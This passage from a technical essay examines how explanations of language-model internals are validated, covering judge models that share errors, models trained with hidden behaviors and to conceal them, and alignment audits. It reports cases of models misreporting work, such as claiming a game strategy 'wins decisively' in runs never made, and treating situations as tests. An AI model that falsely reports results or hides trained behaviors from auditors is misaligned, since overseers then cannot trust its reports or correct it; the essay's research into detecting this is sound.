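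Adding explanations helped only a little. For Qwen 3.5 9B, two of the three kinds of explanation gave statistically significant gains, but these were small compared with the variation between test conditions. Two other scorers showed a similar pattern, while Llama 3.1 8B showed the reverse. An unhelpful explanation could score as well as a good one. In a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the concept for "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", and treated the concept as evidence against that class. Another gave "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" as evidence in favor, and the average score was 0.712 for both.

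Poché and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have contained little that the scorer didn't already know, or that the scorer may have ignored useful information because doing the task itself was easier. Their results fit the second account but don't prove that scorers ignore explanations. Larger models, or models that reason before answering, might behave differently. The clearest gains from explanations came on a dataset whose classes are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where prior knowledge helps less.

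One remedy is to hide the class names, so that the scorer has to predict "Class_0" instead of "surgeon", but an explanation can then succeed by revealing the hidden name. Poché and colleagues tested a baseline explanation that gave the predicted class as the reason for the prediction. It beat every real method they tried, although it contained nothing about how the classifier works. They recommend including such a baseline whenever the names are hidden, and using more items where the target model is wrong.

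A scorer is less likely to succeed without the explanation when the test covers individual SAE features, because it can't guess which of thousands of features it is judging. The near-zero scores with shuffled explanations support this. Success without the explanation is more likely with linear probes, which come with a familiar label. If an auditor tests a detailed description of what a deception probe responds to, a scorer that receives only the word "deceptive" may predict the probe's output just as well. The test supports the description's details only if the full description yields better predictions than that word alone.

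### When the explainer and the scorer share a mistake

Removing clues from the test items and comparing against a baseline don't help if the scorer misunderstands the explanation in the same way as the explainer. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, warn against using one model both to explain and to score. The model might describe a neuron in a code that people can't interpret, or use a concept it has misunderstood, and the explanation could still get a high score because the model interprets it the same way in both roles.

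Suppose a feature fires on insects and spiders, and the explainer, which wrongly counts spiders as insects, labels it "insects". A scorer that makes the same mistake will predict activity in passages about spiders and get a perfect score. A person who knows that spiders aren't insects would predict no activity there and be wrong. A shuffled control wouldn't reveal the problem, because the scorer does use the explanation.

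Oikarinen and Weng followed their own advice by using different models to explain and to simulate, but both came from SigLIP, a family of models that compare images with text. They also calibrated both on the same ImageNet images. Using different models rules out agreement that comes from one model doing both jobs, but two models with such similar training could easily make the same errors.

### Measuring shared errors

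Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so a measure of shared errors has to subtract the agreement expected by chance. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and their errors are unrelated, both will be right or both wrong on a share

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

of the items. Error consistency compares this with the observed share, c_obs:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

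If two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are unrelated, we expect them to be both right or both wrong on 82% of items, so c_exp is 0.82. If the observed figure is 91%, k is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway between the values for unrelated errors (0) and identical errors (1).

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure for multiple-choice questions. Their version, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities that the models give to each option. Observed agreement becomes the average over questions of

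Σ p₁(o) p₂(o)

where the sum runs over the options o, and the chance agreement changes to match.

One study had nine language models judge, without an answer key, whether 39 models had answered difficult questions correctly. Judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation could arise because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% against 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions).

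A scorer might likewise favor an explainer that makes mistakes similar to its own. However, Goel and colleagues say they haven't shown that similarity causes the higher scores. To show this, they would have to make a model less similar to a judge without making it less capable, and nobody yet knows how.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure: how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The average was 60% among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, compared with 33% if they chose randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would probably exceed these random baselines too.

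Both studies found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. This is a problem for auditors because the best scorers are also the most likely to share errors with the best explainers.

### Panels of judges

If one scorer might share the explainer's mistakes, researchers could ask several and look for agreement. The value of this depends on how correlated the scorers' errors are. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent judges is

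n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0, nine judges count as nine. With any higher correlation, n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, however many judges join the panel.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority vote of 100 people served as the answer key. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Unanimous verdicts were still right 90.9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

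Judges that work differently may still make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language models with Jev, the scorer in Chen's experiments, and with a similar model called the Decider, on grading texts such as essays and chatbot replies against written criteria. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. More expensive models from the same companies repeated 95% of Jev's errors and 80% of the Decider's.

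Some of these may not be real errors. Where several people had rated the texts, most of Jev's confident errors were on items the raters disagreed on. The raters may also have followed conventions that were missing from the written criteria and that the models didn't know. Either way, agreement between the models did not reliably predict the human ratings.

### How much another company's model helps

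Using a scorer from a different company is the usual precaution against shared errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested this precaution in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, using judges that chose the better of two responses. Among six leading models, pairs from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, and pairs of Google's Gemini models had 0.40. A panel of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56 and was equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adjusting for item difficulty hardly changed the correlation between leading models.

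Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company share more errors, but the difference was small, at 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on HuggingFace after accounting for accuracy and other characteristics. On HuggingFace, sharing a base architecture added another 8 points.

A difference in capability had a much larger effect. In the experiments by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of a leading model and a small open-weight model had an average correlation of only 0.07. But the small models were right 66% of the time, compared with 89% for the leading ones. Adding five small models to the six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

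Bayes' rule shows what these correlations might mean for explanations. As before, suppose half of the explanations are true, and a scorer passes 90% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. The table gives the probability that an explanation is true if it passes both this scorer and a second one. The strong second scorers have the same pass rates as the first, while the weaker one passes 66% of true explanations and 34% of false ones. The calculation assumes that the error correlations measured by Hossain and colleagues also hold separately among true and false explanations.

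| Second scorer | Error correlation | Likelihood ratio of two passes | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact copy of the first | 1 | 4.5 | 0.82 |
| strong model, same company | 0.40 | 8.1 | 0.89 |
| strong model, different company | 0.42 | 7.9 | 0.89 |
| weaker open-weight model | 0.07 | 7.4 | 0.88 |
| equally strong, independent | 0 | 20.3 | 0.95 |

A second strong model adds useful evidence, but whether it comes from the same company makes almost no difference in this example. The weaker model adds nearly as much because its errors, though more frequent, are more independent. An independent scorer of the same quality would add much more evidence than any of these options.

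These correlations come from judging responses, and they could be higher or lower when models score explanations of units. Using a model from another company also has advantages that the table doesn't measure. It is less likely to understand a private code, and it can't favor its own texts the way the models did in Xu and colleagues' translation tests.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines several precautions. Qwen and Mistral models each write descriptions of SAE features and test the other's. The examples for explaining and for testing come from separate sets of articles, which prevents the overlap that Chen found in delphi. To make generic descriptions less likely to pass, the test also includes up to 50 hard negatives per feature, taken from passages where a similar feature fires but the one being tested doesn't.

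### Published findings as an answer key

Even when people wrote the answer key, a model may already know the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* checked for this with published expert findings by examining its own AI agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent had to work out what each component does in a circuit, a set of components that carry out a task together. GPT-5 then judged which of the experts' published descriptions each of the agent's explanations matched.

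One of the six test cases was a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When the researchers asked Claude about this circuit without running any experiments, it listed individual components by layer and number and described what they do. GPT-5 also recalled the circuit. The explainer, the judge and the answer key were therefore all based on the same paper.

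The agent's work gave few signs of this. Claude never mentioned that it recognized the task, most of its explanations avoided the paper's terminology, and it didn't reproduce the findings perfectly. An auditor who looked for copied phrases or a suspiciously perfect score could easily have missed the problem. For another circuit, which tracks what each box contains, Claude didn't report knowing the published findings but could guess a similar mechanism from the task alone.

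To see how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers corrupted the results of its experiments. They mixed each real result with a randomly rearranged version of it:

(1 − α) × real result + α × rearranged result

The agent's accuracy fell substantially once α passed 0.7. The same happened to a simpler system in which Claude received a fixed set of results and couldn't run its own experiments. Memory alone can't explain the agent's performance, because if Claude were only reciting what it remembered, accuracy should stay about the same as α rises from 0 to 1.

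Below that level of noise, accuracy hardly changed. Claude may have filled the gaps from memory, or enough of the real pattern may have remained for it to interpret the results correctly. Repeating the experiment on an unpublished circuit would help separate these possibilities, because Claude would have no published answer to recall. The researchers also propose a measure that is based on swapping components inside the target model and doesn't need a published answer.

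The experts' findings can also be wrong or incomplete. One paper described a component of Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When the researchers checked 150 passages, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. On this component, a system that repeated the published description from memory would have scored better than one that reported its experimental results.

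## Tests against measured or planted outcomes

A published description can be wrong, and a language model may have memorized it. Researchers can avoid both problems by checking explanations against the target model's behavior. They either change a prompt or an activation and measure how the model responds, or train a behavior into a model and test whether an auditor can find it. Other models may still choose what to change, write the training text for the planted behavior, or judge the results.

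### Predicting the effect of an edit

A user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script that contained a function called randomNum. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9. The correct range is 2 to 11. When researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses had the mistake, so the original names had apparently caused it.

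Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found this case with CHIVE, a system that looks for odd behavior and runs experiments to explain it. It has four steps:

1. The target model answers each prompt 30 times. Most prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognizing the behavior in a single response.
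3. An Opus agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways. The target model answers each edited prompt another 30 times, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 applies the same question to every response.
4. A judge rates how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and CHIVE keeps only the investigations with high ratings.

The agent's explanation may still be wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues don't grade answers against it. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit changes the behavior's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. With 30 responses each with and without the edit, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points, so the gap between 15 and 50 prevents most labeling errors due to chance.

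Another language model, the predictor, then estimates the probability that each claim is true. In the transcript-only baseline, it is given only the claim and the conversation. In the other conditions, it can also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the target model's activations. The tools are an activation oracle and an NLA, both of which learn from text-based questions or guesses, and an SAE with labels from Neuronpedia. The table gives the AUC on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

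| Predictor | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools beat the baseline, and two made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same with Qwen3-8B as the target model. Allowing more calls didn't help, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 optimize each tool's prompts and settings overnight.

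The tools did affect the predictors' answers. The NLA made Opus more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect, which lowered its accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false ones from 74% to 81%. In one conversation, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, but the user hadn't named a streamer. Gemma filled in "xqc", a default value it had copied from an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so Opus wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

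NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior, but a reader could already see both in the transcript. For only 3 of 479 true claims did the descriptions state that the edited part caused the behavior.

### What the CHIVE result leaves open

Karvonen and colleagues call their test a proxy, because anyone who can query the model could run the edit directly. Auditors most need these tools for questions that no such experiment can settle, such as whether a model internally classed a prompt as a likely test without saying so. The comparison also excludes tools that change activations, because using them could come close to running the experiment. The highest possible score is unknown, because some effects may be unpredictable without trying the edit.

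In a blog post about the paper, Karvonen and colleagues add that most of the behaviors were simple. The system cards that developers publish with new models tend to discuss more sophisticated behaviors, and these may have clearer internal representations. System cards often describe what a model believed rather than what caused its behavior. But a statement that a model considered a permissions bypass legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have attempted the bypass without that belief. They advise treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive evidence, and note that most case studies in system cards don't include a comparison with reading the transcript alone.

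The choice of questions also limits the test. The target model's responses determine whether an edit worked, but Opus decided which behaviors were odd and which edits to try. Other models then selected and filtered the claims about Gemma, reducing them from 4,433 to 1,294. Opus can only test causes it thinks of, and it thinks of them by reading text. Someone reading the transcript may be able to guess many of the same causes, which would leave the tools with less to add.

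Two results make this less worrying. GPT-5.5 did as well as Opus when working from the transcript, so being from the investigator's model family gave no visible advantage. The tools also failed to help on the unfiltered claims. But neither result covers causes that Opus never proposed.

Some researchers value these tools mainly for suggesting hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a behavior. They described each behavior to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. For every case and model, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. However, Karvonen and colleagues knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier.

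### Planting a behavior

Auditors can practice on models deliberately trained to have a hidden behavior. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They combined two ways of planting each behavior with two ways of training the model not to disclose it, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

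The researchers planted a behavior in the model with one of two kinds of training data. One was a set of 3,000 conversations in which Claude acted out the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. The other was a set of 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations that had revealed the behavior. To discourage confessions, the researchers trained the model on replies that a language model had rewritten to reveal nothing. A stronger version of this training also penalized the original confessions.

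An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten guesses about that model's behavior. A language model judged whether any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only chat.

The most effective tools used another model to generate many varied prompts. Some of these prompts had the target continue plain text outside the chat format, which raised success to 58.0%. Having the target write the user's next message gave 53.2%, and having it continue a reply that someone else had started gave 51.6%. When the agent had to use these techniques without help, it did no better than with chat.

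Success also depended heavily on how the behavior had been planted. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% for models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations and given the stronger training. Tools that read or changed activations raised average success on the first group from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models with the stronger training.

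Some of the success probably comes from recovering the training data. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behavior may produce similar text when it continues a document. This tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on the easiest group. Another planted behavior was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. When the target wrote user messages, it generated fictional users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to the answer. This tool may find much less when a behavior doesn't come from such a concentrated set of training texts.

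The scores also depend on the investigator agent, which never used plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. With ten guesses, an agent could succeed by luck, for example by listing flattery without examining the target model. Running the agent without access to the target would show how many successes come from guessing.

### Do planted behaviors resemble natural ones?

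In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters when the behavior stays the same. They used seven methods to train 61 models, each with about a billion parameters. The planted behaviors were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. For each behavior, they adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often on relevant prompts.

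The models still differed greatly in how easily activation oracles and other tools could reveal the behavior, and no planting method consistently made it easiest to detect. The most realistic method built the behavior into one stage of the model's original training instead of adding it afterward. Models trained this way were usually among the hardest to interpret.

Detection was even harder after distillation. Szablewski and colleagues trained "students" from a different base model on the outputs of models that already had the behavior. Activation oracles identified the behavior 16.3% of the time in these students, compared with 41.1% in the directly trained models. The researchers suggest that direct training leaves traces of its unnatural text, while students are trained on the behavior only as it appears in their teachers' ordinary replies.

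The CHIVE results suggest that the Taboo game and the randomNum case also differ in where the cause came from. Training planted the secret word in the Taboo game, so an auditor can search the activations for a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. In the randomNum case, the cause was in the prompt, so nothing in the activations would have looked out of place.

The experiment shows that a tool's success on one kind of planted behavior is weak evidence that it will succeed on another. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained with several methods, while holding the strength of the behavior constant. However, a behavior that is harder to detect isn't necessarily more natural, and results from small models trained to favor Italian food may not tell us much about deception in large ones.

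Researchers can also plant features directly in artificial activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built activations as

x = Σ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ

where the fᵢ are 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, bᵢ is 1 if direction i is active and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is its strength. About 20 directions were active at a time, some of them far more often than others. Four SAE designs all explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. They found mainly the most frequent ones.

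This test favors SAEs because the data follow the assumption behind them, that activations are sums of a few directions. But it may also be too hard, because it has one active direction for every 5 dimensions, compared with one for every 7 to 29 in the SAEs the same team trained on Gemma 2 2B.

### Changing activations

A neuron can respond to years without the model using that neuron to reason about years. To test for a causal role, researchers change the unit and observe the output. Ablation sets its activation to zero or to an average value. Steering adds a multiple of its direction d to the model's activations h:

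h′ = h + αd

If a feature really drives answers about tax law, removing it should change those answers and leave others mostly alone.

Even the measured effect of an intervention can mislead. In AuditBench, steering models toward honesty often produced false admissions of misbehavior. The agent followed these leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* used a more specific test, the interchange intervention. Suppose a neuron's explanation is "years", and the model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. Researchers run the model on this prompt again, but give the neuron the activation it had on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should become 2001. In general, the test requires

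τ(M_{a←z}(b)) = τ(M(s))

Here b is the first prompt, s is the second, z is the activation of neuron a on s, and τ extracts the answer from the model's run. The score is the share of prompt pairs for which the equation holds.

The study examined GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. Changing the neurons that the explanations linked to a concept had about as much effect as changing random ones, except for numbers, where it had somewhat more. Changing neurons whose activations tracked the concept had much larger effects, but changing a single neuron was never enough to change an answer in the expected way. Some explanations may still be correct, since many neurons may represent a concept together and the study tried only two tasks per concept.

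The study also tested 300 of the explanations with simulation scores of at least 0.8 against the neurons' activations. On average, the neuron fired on 64% of the examples that fitted its explanation, and the explanation covered 50% of the examples on which the neuron fired. The harmonic mean of these two figures, the F1 score, was 0.56. Among these explanations, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, so a higher simulation score didn't indicate a better explanation.

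In one half of the test, GPT-3.5 wrote sentences that fitted each explanation, so this half has the same weakness as generation scoring. The other half started from text on which the neuron had fired, and GPT-3.5 only judged whether the explanation covered it. For the "stop" feature, this text would include "won't stop", which would show that the explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. The researchers also checked the examples by hand and removed wrong or ambiguous ones.

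Interventions need random controls too. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations while keeping one part fixed at, or close to, its random starting values. On a test of targeted edits to the model's knowledge, these SAEs scored 0.73 and ordinary ones 0.72. The other parts trained normally, so the SAEs were only partly random. In one version, the directions could also move until their cosine similarity with the starting values fell to 0.8, so the learned component could be up to 0.6 times as long as the whole direction. Still, an SAE evidently doesn't need to learn its directions freely to get a good editing score.

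### Swapping components

The swapping measure from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* applies to attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output.

Researchers exchange two sets of weights separately. The KQ weights determine which tokens a head attends to, and the OV weights determine what information it passes on. For each exchange, they compare the model's predictions for the next token before and after, P and Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

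JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = ½(P + Q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The distance between two heads is

dist(h₁, h₂) = ½(√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

A silhouette score then measures how well a grouping of heads fits these distances. For each head, it compares the average distance a to its own group with the average distance b to the nearest other group:

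s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Silhouette scores near 1 mean compact, well-separated groups, and negative scores mean that heads tend to be closer to another group than to their own. The last column of the table is Kendall's tau between the silhouette scores of the AI systems' groupings and how well those groupings agree with the experts' groups.

| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | AI agent's groups (average) | Tau |
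|---|---|---|---|---|
| completing names, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| acronyms, GPT-2 small | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.51 |
| contents of boxes, LLaMA-7B | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | 0.38 |
| object colors, GPT-2 medium | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| completing names, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Both the experts' and the agent's groups scored better than random groups on every circuit, so the measure detects some real structure. Its correlation with expert agreement ranges from strong to almost none. The low correlation for Pythia doesn't necessarily count against the measure, because the published description of one of that model's heads failed a later check. The correlations also can't fully validate the measure, since they rely on the expert findings it is meant to replace.

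Swapping also tests only the grouping, not the explanation. If two heads copy names but an agent describes them as tracking punctuation, the distance between them stays the same. The study presents the measure as a proof of concept.

### Checking the scores with deliberate errors

Another test with a known answer is to damage a correct explanation and check whether its score falls. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that fires on pets.

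| Explanation | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is the share of activating pictures that the explanation covers, and precision is the share of covered pictures that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that are both activating and covered, divided by the number that are at least one of the two. If a neuron activates on exactly the pictures that show pets, the explanations "pet" and "animal" tie on recall, "pet" and "dog" tie on precision, and only IoU scores "pet" above both alternatives.

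Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests. The missing-labels test makes an explanation too narrow by removing a random half of the examples it covers. The extra-labels test makes the explanation too broad by adding random examples until it covers twice as many. A metric passes if its score falls noticeably in more than 90% of cases on both tests.

Of 18 metrics, only five clearly passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve. But Pearson correlation failed the extra-labels test when the researchers calculated it on a mixture of top and random examples, as Bills and colleagues did for simulation. Balanced accuracy, the usual score for detection and fuzzing, failed the same test. CoSy's AUC and MAD failed the missing-labels test.

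Rare features are the main reason. Suppose a feature fires on 10 of 10,000 passages, and an explanation covers those 10 and another 10. Half of its positive predictions are wrong, but its balanced accuracy is

½ × (10/10 + 9,980/9,990) = 0.9995

The F1 score of 0.67 makes the problem obvious. Hard negatives can help balanced accuracy by including more of the mistaken passages in the test.

When a test uses generated pictures, the generator's prompt gives one label for each picture but doesn't list everything else the picture contains. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that such tests can only use metrics that favor overly narrow explanations, and they advise against relying on these tests alone.

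These checks don't need a language model to decide whether the damaged explanation is worse, because random deletion or addition makes it worse by construction. But they assume that the original explanation was right, so the researchers also used neurons with known meanings, such as those in a classifier's output layer, and measured how well each metric ranked correct explanations above wrong ones. Ordinary correlation scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 when calculated on top and random examples. A metric that passes these tests still can't correct for biased examples or labels.

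### Random models as controls

An explanation can be accurate without revealing anything the target model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models of several sizes and on copies with random weights. In one kind of copy, they replaced every weight with random noise with the same mean and variance as the original weights.

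For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smallest models, the trained version had a clearer advantage. A separate control gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so the same word had no consistent representation. This control scored close to chance. That suggests the high scores of the other versions didn't come mainly from the position or number of marks, because the control was scored the same way and would have had those clues too.

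A random network can still preserve information about which word it received, so an SAE trained on it may have a feature that fires on "the". The explanation "the word 'the'" would then be correct. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across different tokens. In the trained models, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers, while in the random models they mostly stayed tied to one or a few.

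Shuffling the explanations tests whether the scorer uses the description, while this control tests whether a high average score is evidence that the SAE found learned computations. If random and trained models score equally well, it is not, even though the descriptions may all be true. SAEs may still learn more from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues claim only that these average scores can fail to show it.

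### Rerunning the experiments

All these tests assume that researchers did what their paper describes. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, an AI system that reruns an interpretability project's code instead of relying on the write-up. It checks whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, whether an independent run gives the same results, and whether the findings hold for new data or another model. It does the replication without access to the original report, and a separate agent then compares the results.

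The team tested MechEvalAgent on 30 projects. AI agents produced 20 of them, 10 replicating known findings and 10 exploring open questions, and people wrote the other 10. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, although this includes problems such as missing packages that don't make a finding false. One AI-written report gave a correlation of 0.66 for a circuit that predicts acronyms. The rerun gave 0.72, and MechEvalAgent found that the difference arose because the original agent had used only some of the examples.

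MechEvalAgent's verdicts matched those of human experts on more than 80% of checks. The system found 67 of the 87 failures the experts had identified and 51 they had missed. Agreement fell to about 45% when it could read only the report or could not run the code.

MechEvalAgent runs on Claude Code, so a language model still interprets the results. Three of the paper's authors served as the experts, one per project, and rated the system's findings after reading them. The system reported a failure if any of its three runs found one, which catches more problems but raises the risk of false alarms.

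Rerunning code can reveal a wrong number or an omitted example, but it doesn't make a circular test independent. For example, the explanation that leaves out "won't" for the "stop" feature would pass again in an exact rerun of generation scoring.

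## Criteria for independent validation in alignment audits

An alignment audit examines whether a model lies, hides what it has done, evades oversight or pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. Auditors mostly study behavior, in staged scenarios and in logs of real use. They turn to interpretability when behavior leaves the motive unclear. For example, a model that reports results from a test it never ran may be confused, or it may represent internally that the report is false, and only the second case would be deception.

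### What a recent audit discloses

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, describes an audit from September 2026. In about 4,100 sessions, Claude Mythos 5 and a version of it without safeguards acted as investigators, putting Mythos 5.1 into simulated situations. Mythos 5 was also the judge, scoring Mythos 5.1's behavior on several dozen dimensions. People wrote most of the roughly 2,100 scenario descriptions. The scores depend on the mix of scenarios, so Anthropic considers them useful mainly for comparing models.

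Anthropic also tested whether Claude models grade a transcript more leniently when told that Claude wrote it. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient by 0.1 points on a ten-point scale, and was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias. Mythos 5, the judge in the audit, therefore seems not to have had this bias. But the test only detects favoritism, and a judge without it can still overlook the same things as the model it is judging.

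The interpretability evidence comes from a separate analysis, in which a Claude-based investigator read transcripts with the help of an NLA and looked for places where the model's internal state differed from what it wrote. Monitoring had already flagged these transcripts as concerning, and most came from an early version of the model. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups. In one example, the model had no way to run code but claimed that its new strategy for a browser game "wins decisively" in its runs. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model "never actually ran it in the session".

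The transcript alone shows that no runs had taken place. The NLA's output is offered as evidence that the model also represented this fact while writing the false report, but the NLA might have derived the fact from the text. It would help to know how often the investigator makes such findings in ordinary transcripts and how often it makes them without the NLA. Anthropic's account of the analysis includes neither comparison.

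Anthropic used a similar method to calculate rates for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score that high means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected something it did. This is a causal claim, and tools that read activations didn't help anyone predict causes in the CHIVE experiments. As cheema points out, Anthropic also gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior.

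Conclusions about risk depend on these audits. As one step in its safety argument, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses the results of the alignment assessment to conclude that severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely to exist unnoticed.

### Nine criteria

The criteria below are a new proposal that draws on the experiments described so far, and nobody has tested them as a set. The pass conditions are judgment calls, and auditors should make them stricter when more depends on the result.

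| | Criterion | Pass condition | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record the provenance of every example and label | An outsider can trace 20 randomly chosen items to their sources and name every model that selected, wrote, filtered or labeled them | Small if logged at the time, but the information may be impossible to recover later |
| 2 | Fix the explanation and predictions before gathering test data | The reported result uses the recorded explanation, threshold and pass mark | Every revision needs new data |
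| 3 | Keep explanation data and test data apart by document, corpus and model family | No documents overlap, and the explanation still passes on another corpus and with a scorer from another family | A second corpus, and perhaps a weaker scorer |
| 4 | Include a random sample with known selection probabilities | The claim holds after weighting | Reading many uneventful transcripts |
| 5 | Repeat with a second retriever or generator | The explanation passes with both, and the auditor reports any difference | Roughly twice the work of gathering examples |
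| 6 | Report explanation-free and shuffled baselines | The real explanation beats both on the same items | A few extra scoring runs |
| 7 | Have people label a blind subsample | Agreement on individual items reaches a level set in advance | About 33 hours for 100 transcripts, with two readers taking ten minutes each |
| 8 | Test at least one prediction by intervention | The effect has the predicted direction and is larger than the effects of random changes | Access to the weights, or many repeated runs with edited prompts |
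| 9 | Limit the claim to the data tested | The claim names the model version, the language and the kind of transcript | A less impressive conclusion |

### Before gathering test data

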